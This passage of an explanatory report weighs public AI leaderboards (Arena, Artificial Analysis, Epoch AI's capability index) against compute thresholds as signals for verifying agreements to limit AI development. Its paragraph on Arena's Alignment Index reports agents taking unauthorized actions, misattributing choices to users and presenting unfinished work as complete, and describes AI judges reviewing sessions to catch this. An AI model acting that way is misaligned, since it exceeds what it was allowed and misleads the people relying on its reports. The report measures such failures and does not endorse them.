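# Public capability leaderboards as monitoring signals for AI agreements

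## What an AI agreement would need to observe, and why computing power may not show it

Public capability leaderboards are websites that rank AI models and update the rankings as new models come out. Arena (earlier Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs each model through a set of tests and combines the results into a single score. Customers, journalists and AI developers use both to see who is ahead.

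Public rankings might one day help monitor agreements to limit AI development, although nobody built them for that. Each government or company in such an agreement would want to know whether the others were keeping to the limit, and a public ranking is one of the few things all of them could look at. Such agreements are still mostly proposals, but the proposals have become specific. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, with the company's own loss figures and a list of drawbacks.

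### Verification and monitoring signals

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. The verifier may be an international agency, a national regulator, or the other parties. It wants to know whether anyone is building a more capable model than the agreement allows. That happens inside a company's data centers, so the verifier has to infer it from what it can see. A monitoring signal is an observation that makes the verifier think a violation is more or less likely.

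How much an observation should change a verifier's suspicion depends on how likely the observation is if the party is cheating, divided by how likely it is if the party is complying. Suppose a verifier starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a developer is over the limit, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then observes something four times as likely from a developer over the limit as from one within it. The odds become 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. That is far from proof, but it may be enough to justify asking for records. An observation equally likely in both cases would leave the probability at 5%, however dramatic it was.

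### Why most proposals count training compute

Most proposals would monitor training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely, has drafted an example international agreement based on this measure. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the thresholds and the reasons for them.

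Under the draft, nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must declare it, get approval in advance and accept monitoring, and the governing body can pause it. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict text. People may keep using models that predate the agreement, even those over the limit. MIRI estimated that a 10^24 FLOP run would cost around a million dollars, and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that much compute to train.

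MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but a model's capability becomes known only after training, "and by then it might be too late". By contrast, a developer can closely estimate a run's compute before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, so nobody should exceed a compute limit by accident. Compute use can also be detected from outside the company, because large runs need thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can monitor.

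MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips it uses as its yardstick, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That assumes every chip sustains about 10^15 operations a second, roughly its rated peak at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a real run would take longer. Someone trying to cheat would therefore need either more chips, which are easier to spot, or more than two years.

Lawmakers have also used computing power as a threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets it at 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and a state agency must review developments every year.

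### Rising algorithmic efficiency

A FLOP limit works as a capability limit only while the capability achievable with a given amount of compute stays the same. But algorithmic efficiency rises as methods improve, meaning that less compute is needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed FLOP limit permits a stronger model each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They worked from a capability index, meaning one number that combines a model's results on many tests, and assumed the relation

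C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared smaller and larger models within three of Meta's model families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). Within a family the training recipe stays the same and only the scale changes. The average k came to 0.168. They then looked at how fast b had risen among the most capable models of their time, and got 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

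The estimate of six is very uncertain. The estimate of k rests on twelve models, and the results differ across the three model families. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly saving in compute, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold saving. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to nine. They also had to assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they lacked the data to test it.

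The rate decides how long a limit lasts. At sixfold a year, a hundredfold saving takes t years, where 6^t = 100. So t = ln 100 / ln 6 = 4.61 / 1.79, or about 2.6 years. Other rates give quite different answers:

| Yearly saving in compute | Where the rate comes from | Years to a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | A 2024 estimate that MIRI cites | 4.2 |
| 4× | Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 2 only | 3.3 |
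| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 2.1 |
| 20× | Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 only | 1.5 |

At the central rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fall below the threshold of MIRI's ban in a little over two and a half years. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, as MIRI's draft allows, but they would have to divide it by six every year to hold capability steady, and each cut would make cheating easier to hide. The sixteen chips that need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP need only about a week to reach 10^22, and MIRI concedes that nobody can reliably monitor clusters that small.

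### Compute outside the main run, and distillation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in a 2025 essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind that policymakers could account for better algorithms by updating the number from time to time. It also described a harder problem, which is that developers now spend compute in ways that the usual count misses or gives too little weight.

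When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute fairly reliably produced a stronger model. Developers then took up reasoning training, a kind of post-training that improves a model's problem-solving and lets it think for longer before it answers. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it treats as the same model plus reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The essay's guess is that the extra training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Some of the gain must come from the longer thinking time during use, which no limit on training would restrict.

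California and MIRI both count post-training, which partly addresses this. But a plain sum gives a FLOP of reasoning training the same weight as a FLOP of pretraining, though the reasoning training may add far more capability. Some compute can also be left out of the total. Developers run existing models to write synthetic training text, which for one small model, phi-4, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. They also train reward models, which supply the feedback during reinforcement learning. The EU counts synthetic data, the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order did not, and according to Epoch AI, reward models go uncounted. Even if a rule covered all of these, weighting them properly would require knowing how much each adds to capability, and nobody has good measurements of that.

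Distillation is probably the most awkward case for an agreement. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. MIRI's draft leaves old models in use, including some trained with compute far above the limit, so strong teachers would be available from the first day. A student could then be much more capable than its own FLOP count suggests, unless the draft's restrictions on research also ruled out distillation. Distillation spreads existing capability more than it creates new capability, but both matter for an agreement. The sixfold rate does not include distillation because Ho and colleagues dropped distilled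 models from their data.

### How much compute the Claude models used

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess at the training compute of most frontier models. On December 4 of that year, Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set performance records. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute was no longer enough to indicate what a model can do. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification on Twitter.

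California set its threshold at 10^26 operations. An inspector who knew everything about every training run but relied only on that threshold would not have flagged most of the year's Claude models.

Within a day, people were arguing about what this meant for proposed agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for most frameworks that rely on verifying compute. One such framework, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. That reasoning fails sooner if frontier training fits into a smaller cluster. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect on agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 used 3×10^26 FLOP, and thought newer methods might reach the same capability with about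 10^26. These figures are one commenter's guesses, but he is right that Kaplan's statement puts a ceiling on only "most" of the models, which leaves room for Anthropic's strongest to have used more.

The statement about Claude undermines a strict limit less than a loose one. It weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a model trained with half that much would still use fifty times the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's ban is set. The compute needed to train such a model would have to fall perhaps another hundredfold before MIRI's ban had the same problem.

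A training run can use only a small part of a company's compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, a 10^26 run costs about $100 million, or around 1% of spending in that quarter. Partly for this reason, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log all of their compute, including the GPU-hours each workload uses. They think the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, and that extra auditing might reduce the error to about 6%. Both the logging and the auditing require access to the company's systems.

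Monitoring only the best-known AI companies would also miss most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. At the chip speed used in MIRI's calculation, 12,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. Even if a real run needed three times as many, it would use about 0.2% of the world total.

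### What still speaks for compute limits

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, treats compute thresholds as a first filter, and defenders of thresholds mostly don't claim that FLOP measures danger. Regulators test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities and restrict only those found to have them. Testing every new model would overburden small companies. Other filters, such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact, track capability less well, and many can be measured only after deployment. Epoch AI is more worried about using compute as a proxy but still expects frontier capabilities to appear where compute spending is highest.

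The same essay dismissed the idea of secret training runs on the grounds that no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That argument looks weaker now, because a training run at MIRI's limit costs about a million dollars, and a million dollars buys more capability every year.

MIRI has a better reply to the efficiency problem: the measured rates come from a world where everyone is free to look for improvements, and its agreement would restrict research on algorithms. Monitors would probably check declared runs against a whitelist of methods that predate the agreement and treat anything newer as a violation. If efficiency then improved only 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold saving would take more than eleven years instead of 2.6.

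This is a serious argument, and whether compute remains a good monitoring signal probably depends on whether it is right. But it also requires the verifier to check for forbidden research, which can go on in small experiments and in people's heads and leaves far less for an inspector to count than a large training run does. MIRI accepts that this would get harder if AI systems able to do AI research spread widely, and that large covert clusters would remain a problem under any limit. A verifier who doubts that the research controls are working needs some evidence about capability itself.

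### The appeal of public rankings

Public rankings offer rough evidence of that kind. They score what a model does, so better algorithms, reasoning training and distillation can raise the score, as can extra compute. But nobody can rank a model before it exists, which is the timing problem that led MIRI to focus on compute. Rankings might still show quickly that something has changed. Ho and colleagues ran simulations in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and under moderate noise their index detected the change within two or three months. It also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations that contained no change. Even if the index never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the verifier's odds that progress had accelerated by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 5% probability to about 12%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the index alongside other evidence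 to flag cases for further investigation.

Public leaderboards provide a signal of that strength at very low cost. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, notes that AI providers often regard benchmarks as a cheap and quick way to measure their models' capabilities frequently. Outsiders can also work cheaply. Ho and colleagues mostly combined existing scores, and fitting their index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks took seconds. Everyone, including a government with no AI industry of its own, can open a public ranking on the same day and argue from the same numbers. Developers don't have to admit inspectors to their data centers or hand over training logs, and that kind of access may be the hardest thing for parties that distrust each other to agree on.

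## How Arena turns users' votes into a ranking

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. People use AI models on the site for free, and by mid-2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. How much a verifier can learn from the scores depends on how Arena calculates them from those votes.

### From a prompt to a vote

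A battle starts when a user types a prompt on any topic. The site sends it to two models and shows the answers side by side without naming the models. If neither answer is clearly better, the user can carry on the conversation with both. The user then votes for one model, "tie" or "both are bad", and only afterwards sees the names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the site's founding paper, explains that the site asks for comparisons instead of grades because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one marking scheme, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

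Anonymity is meant to stop people from voting for a brand. The founders also used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name. A determined user may still work out which model is answering and could then cast false votes.

Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing pairs of models so that each new vote would narrow the error bars as much as possible. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model's chance of appearing is instead "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the ranking and for user experience. At least one model in every battle must be public. The other may be a private variant, which a developer tests under an alias without having to publish its score.

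### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would make a poor ranking, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often than an equally good one that meets strong ones. Arena at first used Elo ratings, as in chess, and in December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. This gives every competitor one rating and predicts each contest from the difference between two ratings. On Arena's scale the prediction is

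P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B stand for the two models' Arena scores. Suppose A leads by 17 points. Then 10^(−17/400) is 0.907, and A should win 1/1.907 of the battles, or about 52%. For a lead of 100 points the power of ten is 0.562, and A should win 64%.

| Lead in Arena points | Expected share of battles won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 17 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
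| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Arena chooses the set of scores that makes the votes most probable. If A and B had met 1,000 times and A had won 640, the best-fitting gap would be 100 points. With many models, no set of scores fits every pair exactly. The best fit is a compromise in which each model's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. A win over a much stronger model therefore raises a score more than a win over a weak one, which was already likely under the formula.

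Arena shows some pairs of models far more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair. If the site shows one pair ten times as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts a tenth as much. This weighting estimates the scores the models would have received if the site had shown every pair equally often.

The formula uses only the differences between models' scores. Adding 500 points to every score would not change any prediction, so votes cannot determine where zero lies. The founders set one model's rating to zero and measured the others relative to it.

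### Error bars and ties

Like opinion poll results, the scores have sampling error. Arena lists a model once its score has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If those 1,000 votes all came from battles with evenly matched opponents and every user picked a winner, the win rate would be uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, or roughly 22 Arena points. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many votes.

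In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena covering January 2024 to April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested the noise by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the error bars overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. Noise can therefore produce a 17-point gap between identical models. Establishing a real 17-point lead from direct battles alone would take about 1,600 battles.

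Arena now publishes a rank spread beside each model's position, running from the best to the worst rank that the error bars allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose error bars lie entirely above its own. Arena counts two models as tied if their spreads overlap. News reports that a company has "taken first place" often describe a change within such a tie, and a verifier could safely ignore those reports.

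### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The error bars reflect only random variation in the sample of votes. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model fits those votes, and Singh and colleagues describe three assumptions the model requires.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes unbiased sampling, so the battles behind each score should fairly represent how that AI model performs. Best-of-N selection breaks this assumption, because when a developer tests several private variants and publishes only the top scorer, the published score partly reflects luck. Uneven numbers of battles may also distort scores. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked several rating systems against results they had held back. According to Michigan Engineering (2025), Bradley-Terry was accurate only when each model had an even number of comparisons, and otherwise could make a newer model look stronger than it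 was. Glicko, a system from e-sports, was more accurate when the numbers were uneven. Arena maintains that its weighting keeps scores unbiased however often it shows each model. Weighting corrects for uneven pairing, but a rarely shown model still has fewer votes behind its score.

It also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. On the table's scale, if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if users have never compared the two. That inference requires the mix of prompts to stay the same, but Arena's mix has changed. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and that mathematics and coding prompts also became more common. A's wins over B and B's wins over C may therefore come from quite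 different mixes of prompts.

Battles must link all the models into one connected network. If two groups of models had never met, or if one group had won every battle between them, the votes would not determine the gap between the groups. The problem is milder when the models are connected by few pairings, but the ranking can still be wrong. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models whose true strengths they had set. The fitted scores ranked all seven correctly when any two models could meet, but put four in the wrong place when only certain pairs could.

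### Retired models and uneven sampling

Removing models can undermine both transitivity and connectedness, and Arena had removed most of its public models. Of the 243 in the audit, Arena's code listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 without notifying their developers. The researchers complained that this affected models with openly published weights most, but the difference is fairly small. Arena had retired about 88% of these models and 80% of proprietary ones. The small number of models left of either kind matters more for comparisons over time.

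In another simulation, the auditors gave four models different strengths on two kinds of task and gradually shifted the battles from one kind to the other. One model, for example, beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When the auditors retired one model halfway through, two of the four ranked higher and two lower than when it stayed. They chose the win rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation shows that retiring a model can reorder a ranking, but not how much retirements have distorted Arena's actual ranking.

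The same mechanism affects comparisons across years. A model that Arena retired in 2024 gets no votes on 2026 prompts. Arena estimates its gap to a current model through a chain of battles with intermediate models, each using prompts from the time of the battle. A 200-point gap between the two models doesn't reliably predict that the newer one would win 76% of battles if they met now. The true rate could be higher or lower, and the published error bars don't cover this uncertainty.

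Arena also showed some models much more often than others. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. The peak was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta, and 3.3% for the startup Reka. These daily peaks come from about 5,800 battles that the auditors scraped, or about 65 a day if spread evenly, so they are imprecise and the highest are probably too high. But a tenfold difference is harder to explain by noise. Models shown more often get narrower error bars, and their developers get more data to train on. Uneven sampling also concentrates battles among the current leaders, leaving fewer that compare them with other models.

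Several of the auditors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they said they began the study after seeing one of their own models appear too rarely. Arena disputed many of their claims, including those about private testing, but not the number of retired models. It promised to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them. It said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer that. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example. The version in force in October no longer mentions such sampling, but its wording would still permit it.

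### What people vote for

Even a perfectly estimated Arena score measures only which answers people prefer. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with experts' votes, so preference tracks quality to a fair degree. But people also like long, neatly formatted answers, and a developer can supply those without making the model more capable.

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The formula no longer uses A's lead alone, but

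(A − B) + c₁ × (extra length) + c₂ × (extra headers) + c₃ × (extra bold) + c₄ × (extra lists)

where "extra" means A's amount minus B's, and the four c's are estimated from the votes together with the scores. Suppose that, between otherwise equal models, the longer answer wins 57% of the time. Length is then worth about 50 points, and a model that leads by 50 only because it writes more loses its lead.

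Style control adjusts only for measured features, and the original four do not include flattery or a confident tone. It can also overcorrect by penalizing answers that are longer because they contain more information. It does not test whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that considers both factual accuracy and preference.

Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, users in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. The new battles also brought harder and longer prompts, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added past votes. A model's score can therefore change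 even when the model hasn't, so anyone tracking scores over months also has to read the changelog.

Arena's users are also unrepresentative of the general public. Singh and colleagues note that they lean towards software developers. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, users mentioned *Star Trek* in dozens of questions and Chaucer in none.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena's text ranking still uses votes, but some of its newer rankings don't. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or web search. Arena assigns a model at random to each working session and records whether the user marks the task as done, praises or complains, or accepts a correction, and how the model handles its own errors. Because the assignment is random, differences in average results reflect the models rather than the kinds of users who chose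 them. A model's score is its improvement over a baseline, typically the average of all the models. On August 13, the ranking covered 49 models and about 1.8 million sessions, with Claude Opus 5 first at +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol second at +10.86% (Arena, 2026).

Such a baseline rises as better models join, which lowers the scores of models that have not changed. In November Arena tied the scores to a set of established models to prevent this, according to the copy of its changelog in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. This is the closest Arena has come to a stable scale, but it keeps redefining what it measures. In September it changed how it scores responses to correction, and in October how it scores command-line errors. In November it dropped a measure of calls to nonexistent tools because leading models had almost stopped making them.

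In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorized actions, attribute things to the wrong source (such as crediting the user with a choice they never made), or present unfinished work as complete. Arena first relied on users' objections to detect these failures, but in November it began having AI judges from several companies review every sampled session in full. Measured failure rates generally rose because the new method caught more failures, not because the models had become less trustworthy. The order of the models stayed broadly the same.

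HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that Arena was valued at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January. Annualized revenue was $30 million in January, and Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put it at $100 million by June, from paid evaluations. Arena has sold these detailed performance analyses, which are based on users' feedback, to AI developers and other companies since September 2025, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

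The developers Arena ranks are among its customers. This is a conflict of interest for a company that presents itself as a neutral third party, although it doesn't show that payment has influenced any score. Outsiders can partly check the rankings because Arena, then called LMArena, published the code that computes them. However, it releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can rerun the method but can't confirm every published score. Governments relying on the ranking would probably want the rest of the data.

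### What a monitor can read from the ranking

The order of models is the most dependable part of the leaderboard, as long as their error bars don't overlap. A verifier can see which developers' public models users prefer and whether a company that used to trail has caught up.

Arrivals are also easy to see because Arena dates them. GPT-6 Astra joined the web development ranking on September 5, 2026, the agent ranking on September 8 and the text ranking on September 11. But Arena lists only models that are publicly available or that their developers have publicly committed to releasing within two weeks. An arrival therefore marks a release, and the training run that an agreement might have forbidden could have ended months earlier.

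A monitor can use the gaps between models' scores to see which models are pulling ahead. If a newcomer beat the previous leader by 100 points on the same ranking, and their error bars were far from overlapping, its developer would have made an unusual advance in something users value, and a verifier could reasonably ask how. Small gaps are harder to interpret. When two models both answer a question correctly, users can judge them only on style and similar qualities, so models with similar Arena scores can still differ greatly on problems that few users pose.

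A score measures a model's strength relative to other models, not its absolute capability. If two rival developers each release a model that beats its own predecessor 76% of the time, both gain 200 points, but the gap between the rivals stays the same. Once Arena retires the two predecessors, new battles between the rivals' models don't show that both improved. A score of 1500, for example, also doesn't correspond to any particular ability, such as doing AI research unaided. The votes may barely reflect the abilities that worry governments most, because Arena's founders screened prompts for unsafe content to prevent misuse.

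The parties to an agreement could try to avoid this problem by setting the limit relative to a named model, for instance by asking for an explanation whenever a release scores more than 100 points above that model. This would work only while the named model stayed in battles and kept receiving votes on current prompts. Arena's present policy allows the site to retire a model as soon as its developer releases a newer one in the same series.

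## How Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI combine tests into one score

Tests with fixed questions avoid part of this problem. A model's result doesn't depend on which other models are on the site, and a developer's new model can take the same test as its old one. But a single test covers few skills and a narrow range of difficulty, so some organizations combine many tests into a capability index. Artificial Analysis chooses a set of tests, runs them itself and averages the results. Epoch AI gathers results from many sources and estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together.

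The parties to an agreement could use either index to write a rule such as "no developer's best model may gain more than X points a year". This would limit capability directly, without anyone counting chips. The rule would work only if a point represented roughly the same gain in capability from one year to the next.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The current version of the index, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

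| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Carry out long business projects with thousands of files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated office apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software well enough for its maintainer to accept | 15% |
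| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks on a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer 3,000 factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for not inventing answers) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

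For most tests, Artificial Analysis multiplies a model's percentage score by the test's weight and adds the result to the model's total. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 0.15, so the test contributed 6.9 of the model's 58 points. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis combines pass-or-fail checks with comparisons between two models' work, judged by AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, into a rating like Arena's. It converts the rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 65.6%, worth 9.8 points. It freezes this figure when it adds a model, so models added later can't lower it.

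The weights reflect a judgment about which work matters. A model that improves by 20 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science gains 3 points on the index, but the same improvement on GDP.pdf adds only 1. Governments worried about AI that can do research would probably weight the tests differently from a company choosing an office assistant.

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on October 27, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. In early September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had both scored 53 on version 4.3. Astra scored four points higher on version 5, and Fable 5.1 was no longer in the top three.

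The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. (The weights of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released.) Kimi trailed Opus 5.5 by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Given their share of the combined score, these two new tests account for about 7 of the 12 points. A verifier who attributed the wider gap to the models rather than the new tests could have concluded that open-weight developers had suddenly fallen behind.

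### How Epoch AI estimates ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), builds on the work of Ho and colleagues, which Google DeepMind funded. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a test:

P(success) = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

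A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the same gain requires about 35 points.

Epoch AI's formula is nearly the same as Arena's, with a test in place of the second model. As with Arena, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so Epoch AI fixes two scores by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

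Those two models can also serve to link others that never took the same test. Suppose Model A took only an easy test and Model B only a hard one, with these invented scores:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | 50% | 5% |
| GPT-5 (150) | 88% | 73% |
| Model A | 73% | – |
| Model B | – | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = slope × (ability − difficulty). On the easy test, the left side rises from 0 for Sonnet to about 2 for GPT-5 over 20 points of ability, so the slope is 0.1. Sonnet scores 50%, so the difficulty equals its ability, 130. On the hard test, the left side rises from about −3 to 1, so the slope is 0.2 and the difficulty is 145.

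Model A's 73% corresponds to 1, so 0.1 × (A − 130) = 1 and A is at 140. Model B scored 50%, so it is at 145, five points ahead of A despite its much lower percentage. In practice Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once instead of solving for one test at a time, and most links run through several models.

Epoch AI originally calculated a single best-fitting set of values. In 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates how plausible each possible set of values is. The method starts with wide, flat assumptions about ability and difficulty and narrows them using the test scores. Each test has its own noise level, which shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. For example, a test with a typical error of 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50% has a typical error of 6 points for one expected to score 90%. The published ECI is the average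 of the plausible values, with a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The two fixed models have no error range because Epoch AI uses them to define the scale.

The ECI calculation doesn't use a model's release date, developer or training compute, so a high ECI can count as separate evidence against a developer that reports little compute.

The error ranges would make small violations of a yearly limit hard to confirm. In Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1, with a range from 145.3 to 148.5. If two models a year apart both had ranges that wide, and their errors were independent, the measured gain would be uncertain by a little over 2 points either way. Under a limit of 10 points a year, a measured gain of 11 would be weak evidence of a violation.

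A single score can also understate a specialized model's abilities. In *Epoch Capabilities Index*, its FAQ page on the index, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so an agreement could set limits for those fields as well. But a model needs enough test results in a field to get a score there.

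### Did the indices detect the acceleration of 2024?

Epoch AI has used the ECI to look for a change in the pace of progress, which is close to what a verifier would want to do. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score to date when they came out. It fitted two joined straight lines to those record scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend.

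The best date was April 8, 2024. The record rose by about 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the change to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much or when. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its estimated date from March 2023 to August 2024. The statistical comparison favored a trend with a bend over a single straight line by a factor of 5.7, enough to raise a verifier's estimate of the chance that progress had sped up from, say, 5% to about 23%. That result used about 20 months of data after the bend, whereas detection took only two or three months in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

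Epoch AI also compared the bend only with a straight line, not with smooth exponential growth. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about their own detector, which looks for one sudden change although real accelerations may be gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, used a harder test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. It applied this to four measures:

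- the ECI;
- the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML.

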